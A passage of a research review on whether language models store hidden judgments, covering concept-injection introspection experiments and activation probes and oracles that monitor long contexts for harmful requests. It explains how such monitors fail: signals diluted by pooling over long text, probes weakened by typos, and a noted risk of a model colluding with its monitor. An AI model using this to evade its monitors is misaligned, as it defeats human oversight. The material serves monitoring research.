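Researchers would train a separate probe at the end of each instruction, at several points in the neutral text and at the last token. The probe at the end of the system message should score 50%, and a higher score would mean the design is flawed. The experiment also needs a separate control for authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) sends the same instruction either in its real role or as a labeled line of text, while keeping the order of messages fixed.

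To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers could take a prompt in which the system message asks for English, the user writes "Answer in French", and the model answers in English. They would replace the states at the end of the user's request with those from a run in which the system message also asks for French. The words at that position are the same in both runs, so if the model now answers in French, it was using something it had stored there about the system message.

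That could be a conflict signal or just a copy of the system's instruction. A second patch could help distinguish them if it comes from a run where the system message asks for German, which also conflicts with the user's request. If this patch leaves the answer in English while the patch from the French run changes it, a stored conflict signal is more likely.

Researchers would need to patch each layer separately, because a patch at the end of the second instruction could fail just by coming too late in the network. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, changed one keyword in simple instructions to Llama models, for example from "fruit" to "metal". Swapping the states at the keyword often changed the answer in early layers but almost never in later ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the state at the last token began to work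 only after the keyword swap had mostly stopped working. Swapping tokens that were identical in both prompts had no effect at any layer.

The three views predict different results:

| Position | Recording view | On-demand view | Local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of "Answer in French" | The probe finds a conflict, and the patch changes the reply | The probe finds no conflict, and the patch has little effect | The probe finds a conflict if it matters there, and the patch may change the reply |
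| Neutral text | A copy of the signal may remain | No conflict signal | The signal fades |
| Last token before the reply | The model retrieves the stored signal | The signal appears for the first time | The signal becomes active again |

An instruction tells the model what to do, so reading "Answer in French" might itself prompt a comparison with the system message. A conflict signal at that point would then not rule out the on-demand view. A conditional instruction would give a clearer result. If the user writes "Answer in French if I ask about restaurants", the instructions conflict only if the user asks about restaurants. Researchers could check whether the model marks the potential conflict when it reads the instruction or only when that question comes up.

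## Can a model consult an earlier internal state that the text does not show?

In the travel guide example, the model can always go back to the word "Sydney" and judge the claim again, which weakens most evidence for the recording view. Researchers can rule out this explanation by changing a model's hidden states without changing the text. If a later answer reflects the change, the information must have come from stored states, because the text contains no trace of it.

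An experiment on this question can easily let the model work out the answer from the text by accident. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined apparent evidence that Llama models can access their own hidden states. The models had learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from those states. For one kind of label, simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words did at least as well. For the other kind, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

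### A concept added to the cache and then removed

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled out the text as a source in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. It had five steps:

1. They built a steering vector for a concept such as cats by comparing the model's states on prompts asking it to talk about cats with its states on prompts asking it to talk about anything.
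2. They added this vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model built the key-value cache for a first user message and a fixed, almost empty reply.
3. They removed the vector.
4. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and began the reply with "The answer is".
5. They measured the probability that the next token would be "yes", and compared it with the same conversation without an injection.

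The text was identical in both runs. The model generated no text while the vector was active, so it could not infer the injection from its own odd output. The vector was also removed before the question was asked. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the cache.

In the first message, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials. With only this information, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document describing how cached keys and values make earlier states available to later positions, along with the abstract of a study that had found similar abilities in Claude models. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. These figures are next-token probabilities averaged over nine concepts, not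 shares of written replies.

It is less clear that the explanation of the mechanism caused the improvement, because the document was part of the injected message and so also gave the model more altered positions to read. An earlier account of the experiment, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tested this with the "cat" vector. The probability of "yes" was 53% with the document and 4% with filler text of the same length. It was 22% when the prompt included the document but gave the wrong location for the injection.

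The newer version of the study tested 24 prompts and found more mixed results. When models were asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the average of the accuracies with and without an injection was 68% to 84%, with filler text giving the best result. On Llama-3.3-70B, the document explaining the mechanism lowered this average from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of the runs without an injection. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the document. Several models can therefore use the altered cache, but explaining the mechanism does not help every model.

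### The signal weakens before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tracked the answer through the network with the *logit lens*, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, "yes" began to appear around layer 48. Its probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model can therefore write "no" even when "yes" was almost certain a few layers earlier.

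The evidence for detection is the gap between the run with an injection and the run without one. A high reading at layer 60 isn't enough by itself, because in vgel.me's tests the later part of this rise also occurred, to a lesser extent, when there was no injection.

The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order, asked for a number, and read the probabilities at layer 62. They measured the mutual information between the injected and predicted concepts,

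$$I=H(\text{predicted})-H(\text{predicted}\mid\text{injected}),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. The result was 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 with the best of the 24 prompts. Performance was very uneven. With the document, the model nearly always chose "programming" when that was the right answer, but it also chose it in 43% of cases overall, and it almost never identified bread.

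These results show that a later position can use a state that the text does not reveal. Sofroniew and colleagues raised this possibility after failing to find a constantly active emotional state. But the stored state was a concept rather than a judgment, so Qwen may have judged that something was out of place only when it read the question, which would fit the on-demand view. The first message had also told the model to expect injections, which may matter because Llama-70B stored flags on list items only when the task came first.

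The injection was also stronger and more unusual than anything a model would normally store. In a more natural test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Qwen that behaves in misaligned ways to compute the first turn's cache, then switched back to the original model for the question. The probability of "yes" rose by 0.8 points on questions about the change but by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, so they do not count this as detection.

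### A word that Claude did not choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) describes an experiment on Claude models that is closer to ordinary use. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next message whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Claude usually called it an accident.

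Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a "bread" vector added to the hidden states at the tokens of the original sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other Claude models also showed it.

Three controls narrow down the explanation:

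- A vector for some other random word did not have the same effect, so the injected concept had to match the word in the reply.
- Adding the "bread" vector after the reply, at the question about whether it was an accident, did not have a similar effect either. The concept had to be present before the word.
- Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the vector had not simply overwritten it.

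If Claude had judged the word using only the text, the injection would have made no difference. Lindsey suggests that the model stores its prediction of what it will say as an intention and later compares the word with it, perhaps using concordance heads like those that checked the color of a banana in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

However, the vector was applied across the whole sentence, so Claude could have worked out afresh which word the sentence would bring to mind, using cached states that now associated the sentence with bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing from the raw input and looking up a finished intention. A better test of a stored intention would change only the state at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first word.

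In a related experiment, Lindsey added a concept vector to the tokens of a sentence and asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models got both tasks right well above chance. The same positions can therefore hold both the words of the text and a concept absent from it, and the model retrieves one or the other depending on what it is asked.

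### From a disturbance to a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how a model comes to report an injected concept vector. They used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected the vectors at layer 37. They found two groups of features. *Evidence carriers*, most common in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in many directions. *Gates*, in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

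When the researchers returned the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it. No small group of evidence carriers had a comparable effect.

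This ability depends on training after the model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, first distinguished the two cases after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training it only to imitate good replies did not produce this result. In Gemma, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%.

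The default "No" may help explain why Qwen's signal weakens in its final layers, although nobody has tested whether the same kind of circuit is responsible. The Gemma study provides little evidence about retrieval. Disabling whole attention layers after the injection had minimal effects on detection, which suggests that the circuit mostly reacts to a disturbance already present at the final position. In the Qwen experiment, attention first had to bring the information to that position from the cache.

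### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

The simplest objection is that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect strong injections in the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But these injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injections and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects correlated at 0.999.

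Larger models pass this control more convincingly. Lindsey found that injections did not increase how often Opus 4.1 answered yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injections shifted the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the answer to the question about injections. But answers to questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injections did. Uncertainty about the answer may therefore explain part of the effect.

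A harder test for a bias toward "yes" uses questions that resemble the real one, which is whether the model itself received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection. At many injection layers, it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the more favorable settings, 29% of its coherent replies under injection reported feeling as though it had hands. At such settings it said "yes" more often to the real question, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect there.

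Macar and colleagues tested the objection that a concept vector works only by pushing the model toward "yes". If it did, the opposite vector should push toward "no". They subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions led the model to report an injection. Disabling the features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

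The most direct way to address the objection is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though its yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Because the researchers made injections only at the sentences, the information had to reach the answer through attention to stored states.

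This worked only for injections in early layers, and accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. Adding a large vector near the input may be much like garbling the words, which a model could notice without being able to inspect its own states. But the garbling exists only in the hidden states, so these experiments still show that a model can use stored information that the text does not contain.

### An anomaly without its content

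A model may also detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. If the models had partial access to the content, these guesses should have been related to the injected concept.

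The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. In the main experiment, the injection continued while the model wrote. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the prompt, detection changed little, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. The model seems to have detected a disturbance first and identified the concept later, with help from the vector still steering its output.

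Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections in particular. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injection. Even with a third answer option for manipulation through the text, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that they were detecting that something was unusual, rather than detecting injections specifically. Nobody has yet given this three-way test to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the injection confined to the cache.

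The test with nine concepts in a shuffled list partly answers the objection about content. Neither a generic alarm nor a tendency to say "cat" would help the model choose the right number. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Identification was best with a prompt for which yes-or-no detection was at chance, and in the two larger models the two abilities did not correlate significantly across prompts.

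How much these objections matter depends on whether the claim is that a model introspects or only that it consults an earlier state. For Singh and colleagues, introspection requires both access to internal states beyond what the input provides and a representation that is *about* those states. Consulting an earlier state requires only the access, which injection guarantees by design. An alarm with no content would still be information from the cache that the text does not show. But it would be a poor substitute for a stored verdict, because a model asked about the guide has to identify which claim was false.

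### Asking a model to keep a number in mind

In the injection experiments, researchers supply the hidden state. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models create one themselves. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply stating that the model had chosen, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model holds one number in mind and answers honestly, then

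$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid i)=1,$$

where $i$ is the number in the question. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05. They denied every number, or nearly so.

A sum close to 1 doesn't show that a model has chosen a number, either. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with a range of 1 to 10, but 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and zero with a range of 1 to 30. With the range of 1 to 10, it said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The conversation before the question was always the same, so the cache should also have been the same, apart from small numerical differences, and a number stored there would not have changed between trials. The spread of answers fits better with a model that estimates, each time, how plausible the guess is.

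The scores near zero are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B usually answered "no" when asked about injections, even when its late layers strongly favored "yes". A model with a similar default could answer "no" when asked about a number it had stored. Huang and colleagues measured only answers, so they could not tell whether the number was missing or the model had failed to report it.

In a longer game, the model had to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o first contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and GPT-4o mini after about 41. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of games.

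A control experiment by Huang and colleagues weakens their conclusion that the main problem is keeping the object in mind. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had, it finished 21% of games, and the first contradiction came slightly earlier on average, after about 68 questions. Supplying the correct rankings of the objects as well raised the share of finished games only to 27.5%. Most of the failures would therefore have happened even if the model had remembered the object perfectly. The models in both tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

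### Why a cache can hold a state that the model never creates or uses

Training does little to reward a model for choosing a secret number. When a person in a training text says "I've thought of a number", the model has no way to know the number. It best predicts the reply to "Is it 7?" by matching the share of people who would say yes at that point. Choosing 4 in advance would make its predictions worse. By contrast, the text and the model's knowledge determine whether a claim is false, so judging the claim early can improve later predictions. A model's failure to hold a secret number is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't record judgments.

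Models can keep a word active when the prompt supplies it. Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and found the concept in their hidden states as they wrote. The concept was weaker when the models were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 it faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had little effect on the words written. But attention could fetch "aquariums" from the instruction, so the experiment did not test whether a model can choose a word and store it with no copy in the text.

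A state can also be present long before a model learns to use it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered the hidden states at one of them and asked which it was. They compared the model's answer with a linear probe at the last token of the prompt:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
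|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was almost equally easy to decode at both stages, but only the later model could report it. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the released model's reporting accuracy to 37.7%.

Some of the trace does not depend on training. In networks with random weights, a probe could identify the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. These networks were given no question and could not have answered one. Attention carries some of any large disturbance forward, whether or not the model uses it. A probe that finds a signal on neutral tokens may therefore be reading a leftover trace rather than a judgment that the model has copied there for later use.

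An experiment could test separately whether a model can create a hidden state and whether it can use one. Researchers could repeat the number game and add a vector for "four" to the cached states of the reply in which the model says it has chosen. If the model then answered "yes" to 4 and "no" to the other numbers, it could use a hidden number but had failed to create one in the original game. If it still answered "no" to every number, the logit lens could show whether a "yes" to 4 had appeared in the late layers before the default "no" replaced it.

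## What a monitor should read in a long context

Reading a model's hidden states directly helps a safety monitor because they can hold information that the model can't report, as in the early OLMo 3 checkpoint. But a context of 900,000 tokens has 900,000 positions at every layer, so the monitor's designer has to decide which ones to read and how to combine them.

The three views suggest different places for a monitor to read. If a model records judgments while reading, the monitor should read the passage itself and the tokens that close it, such as the period after "Sydney" in the travel guide. On the local view, the passage and the point just before the reply are good places to read, but the neutral text between them is not. If a model forms judgments on demand, the passage may hold only the claim, and the judgment should appear just before a reply that depends on it. If the user asks only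 about hotels, the model may never form a judgment about Sydney, and the monitor would have to ask a question that requires one.

### Probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the most informative test on very long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a short request with a very large amount of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

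Each probe scores the state $x_j$ at every one of $n$ positions, using a layer halfway through the model, and then pools the scores into one. The simplest probe takes the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j .$$

The other probes first pass each state through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers $y_j$. An attention probe then works much like an attention head with a fixed query. For each of its $H$ heads, $q_h$ determines how much weight a position receives and $v_h$ determines its score:

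$$f_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)\,(v_h^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)} .$$

A hard-maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring position for each head:

$$f_{\text{max}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,v_h^{\top}y_j .$$

A rolling-window probe takes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. For one head, with $\alpha_j=\exp(q^{\top}y_j)$, this is

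$$f_{\text{window}}=\max_{t}\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j\,(v^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j} .$$

The researchers set each probe's alarm threshold on separate data, where they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The main results were:

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
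| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Hard maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

All six probes worked reasonably well on short prompts, but on long ones the results ranged from missing nearly every attack to flagging most harmless texts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed attacks in long contexts but raised no false alarms on long harmless text, although they write that attention weighting triggers too often on long contexts.

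Training on long prompts solved that problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states of prompts that long don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The rolling window did nearly as well without any long training examples.

### How pooling dilutes a signal

An invented example shows how length alone can defeat a mean. Suppose that every token of a 50-token harmful passage scores 8, that every other token scores −2, and that the monitor raises an alarm above zero. In a prompt with 150 other tokens, the mean is 0.5 and the monitor catches the passage. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is

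$$\frac{50\times 8+899{,}950\times(-2)}{900{,}000}\approx -1.9994,$$

which is almost the same as for a text with no harmful passage. The maximum is 8 in both prompts.

Attention pooling reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. If the probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the passage receives 87% of the weight in the short prompt but only 0.1% in the long one. For the passage to receive half the weight in the long prompt, each harmful token would need about 18,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Training on short prompts doesn't require such a large ratio, which probably explains why the probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

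Gemini's states must have contained a usable signal of the harm, which the mean probe averaged away. The rolling-window probe read the same layer of the same model and missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, with few false alarms. The attention probe trained on long examples supports the same conclusion, since it used the same pooling formula as the attention probe that failed. By contrast, when guardrail models missed harmful passages in long texts, part of the problem was their own attention to those passages.

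The rolling window's success shows that a monitor can detect a local signal of harm in a very long text. It doesn't show that this signal affects Gemini's replies, because the experiment measured detection, not the effect of changing the states. The small network inside the probe might also infer harm from states that encode only what the user asked for. Since the highest score can come from any window, including one at the end of the prompt, an alarm alone doesn't prove that the model stored the judgment where the request appears.

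In a simpler experiment, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives models a list that pairs names with tasks, adds irrelevant text, and asks for the task of one name. A probe at the end of the question could recover information about the right task even on trials where the model answered wrongly. This gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses can help a monitor that only has to flag harmful requests, because the monitor can detect what the model fails to act on. The gap becomes a problem if the monitor's operator treats the score as a prediction of what the model will do.

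### The cost of taking a maximum

A maximum avoids dilution, but it gives every part of a harmless text a chance to set off an alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 900,000 windows has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.9}\approx 59\% .$$

In a text with 1,000 windows, it would be only 0.1%. To keep false alarms to 1% of the long texts, the rate per window would have to fall to about one in 90 million. Real windows overlap, so there are fewer independent chances for a false alarm, but the problem still grows with length. A threshold set on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones. This is a likely reason the 20-head maximum flagged 82.14% of long harmless texts but only 1.12% of short ones.

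*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a weighted average that is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. The score $s_j$ at each position gets a weight proportional to $\exp(s_j/\phi)$, where $\phi$ is a temperature. A very low temperature gives nearly the maximum, and a very high one gives nearly the mean. In the example with the 50-token passage, the passage gets 55% of the weight at a temperature of 1 but less than 1% at a temperature of 2. The right temperature depends on the length of the text, so a fixed temperature doesn't remove the problem.

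Requiring evidence from several places may work better. In the invented example, a rule that three independent windows must fire would lower the false-alarm rate from 59% to about 6%, though the real gain would probably be smaller because false alarms tend to cluster within a text. The 50-token passage would still set off the alarm, because it contains five separate ten-token windows. He and colleagues use a related rule, but with overlapping windows. Their exchanges about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the results don't show how well the rule works at 900,000 tokens.

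In the same experiments, probes on the outputs of the attention or MLP layers consistently did better than probes on the residual stream, which suggests that a monitor should read those outputs instead. One possible reason is that the stream accumulates everything earlier layers have added, while each layer's output contains only what that layer adds.

### Reading a single position near the reply

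Many monitors read only the last token of the user's message, without pooling. This works if the model has brought the relevant judgment to that token, but it makes the monitor depend on a single state.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested such a probe on messages with ordinary typing errors. A single typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. When messages had about three small errors each, mostly near the end, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The errors left the meaning of nearly all the messages intact.

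Averaging the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to 0.87 percentage points. Passing each state through a small network and then averaging over the whole message reduced it to 0.30 points. But when every second word contained a typo, the whole-message probe lost 16.81 points, more than the probe that read a single token. Pooling therefore works well against a disturbance in one place but can work badly when disturbances occur throughout the text.

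When typos came near the end of a message, adding a short, fixed piece of text after the message removed most of the loss, and the probe still read only one token. By the end of this text, the effect of the typos had mostly faded, and the loss was only 0.6 points. David and colleagues copied the model's key-value cache, added the text to the copy, read the probe at the end of the text, and discarded the copy. The model then replied from the original cache, so the added text didn't affect its reply.

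Datasets left out of the training data hurt the probe's performance more than typos did. Before adding any typos, the researchers tested several kinds of probe on such datasets, and the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

### Asking a question before reading

The added text can also be a question about the property the monitor is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They added a question after a passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the model's state at the last token of the question. They call this method *prompted probing*.

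Adding the question worked better than an ordinary probe at the last token, especially when there were few training examples. Using the model's yes-or-no answer directly also worked well and needed no training data. But with enough data, all the probes beat the model's answers, by the most when judging whether the model's own replies to obscure factual questions were correct.

Asking only after the passage worked almost as well as asking both before and after it, and it can take much less compute. Suppose a monitor checks a 900,000-token context for 20 kinds of content. If each question comes first, the model has to read the context 20 times, for a total of 18 million tokens. If the questions come last, they can share one reading. With a copied cache, the monitor can reuse the reading the model already did to prepare its reply. Twenty questions of 30 tokens would then add only 600 tokens,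 although each of those tokens still has to attend to the whole context.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, examined what makes the added question useful. They tested three open models on 13 sets of harmful and harmless prompts, always leaving the set under test out of the training data. These are the changes in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding no text:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
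|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B" | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to classify the message helped about as much with meaningless labels as with the real categories. Naming the real categories helped more mainly when the monitor had to keep its false-positive rate very low. The gains were smallest for Qwen, where the ordinary probe was already close to perfect. But asking Llama to classify the message by length made the probe slightly worse.

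### Whether the question creates the judgment

If the on-demand view is right, an appended question may produce the judgment that the monitor then reports. Whether this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. A filter for dangerous requests needs a correct judgment, even if the model formed it only in response to the question. But an investigator who wants to know whether a model had already judged a claim false can't learn this from a judgment that the question produced. The travel guide's user might hear nothing about the Sydney claim because the model never judged it, even though an appended question would produce a clear "false".

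The instruction with "A" and "B" made harmful messages easier to separate from harmless ones, even though it didn't mention harm. This suggests that the question often prompts the model to gather information rather than giving it the idea of malice. It doesn't prove that the model had already judged the messages, because the classification task could have prompted it to work out what kind of message it was reading.

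Tillman and Mossing give two possible explanations for their results. The question might make the model collect summaries it had already stored at earlier tokens, as the recording view suggests, or it might draw out knowledge that was only implicit in the model's weights, as the on-demand view suggests. With enough training data, a probe that took the maximum of sparse-autoencoder features across the text did about as well without any question. They take this as a sign that the implicit knowledge may not add much. But recognizing harassment or violence in a short passage is easy for GPT-4o, and a contradiction between two distant statements might leave no signal until someone asked about it. Poulis and colleagues also found that a question can change the truth direction, which is another reason not to assume that probes with and without a question read the same judgment.

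Asking the model a monitoring question also tells it that it is being monitored. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might learn to collude with the system it monitors, especially if both share the same weights, and that the question could trigger the collusion. A probe that adds no text avoids giving the model this cue. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of collusion, since prompted probes were good at detecting the model's own factual errors. But GPT-4o had no known incentive to hide those errors, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has one.

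### Reading facts instead of verdicts

If the passage contains only a claim, a monitor can read the claim and judge it elsewhere. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) applies this idea with *propositional probes*, developed from earlier work on binding. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", these probes produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

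The method first uses probes at individual tokens to identify the people and their occupations. It then compares the states at those tokens within a *binding subspace*, a set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It turns pairs with high similarity into statements.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The tests most relevant to monitoring involved prompt injections, hidden triggers from training, and gender bias. In each, the model's answers misrepresented the text, while the statements from the probes remained faithful to it. The model's internal record of the facts can therefore be more reliable than its answers.

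In the travel guide, such a probe could produce CapitalOf(Australia, Sydney), and a separate program could check this against an atlas. The monitor would then need no falsehood signal, so this is the safest way to read the passage if the on-demand view is correct. But *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* tests the method in a closed world, with a fixed list of relations and possible values. If the designer had left capitals off that list, the monitor would miss the mistake. The method also can't show whether the model believes the claim, and it seems poorly suited to detecting harmful requests, because the same facts can serve many purposes.

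### Models that answer questions about hidden states

A more flexible method puts the question to a second model instead of the one under observation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The prompt to such an oracle contains a placeholder token for each hidden state, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the observed model's state $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

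$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert} .$$

The question never enters the observed model's context, so it can't cause that model to form a judgment. Training also takes fairly little compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples, which took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads hidden states. On models trained with facts about fictional people, the oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time when the prompt contained only the person's name. An oracle can therefore recover information that is absent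 from the text, but it is often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that when pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems by using better training questions and states from several layers, but the oracles still often made up details. Asking the same question ten times helps identify reliable answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least 80% of the samples agreed on, accuracy at naming a secret word rose from 46.6% to 94.3%. But this left an answer in only 19.4% of cases, so a monitor using this rule would have nothing to report most of the time.

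An oracle's answers also depend on which positions it is given. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle was given only the state at the last token, and 2.10 when it was given the states at the last 50. The relevant information was apparently spread over many positions. In a very long context, a monitor would still need another way to choose which 50 tokens to show the oracle.

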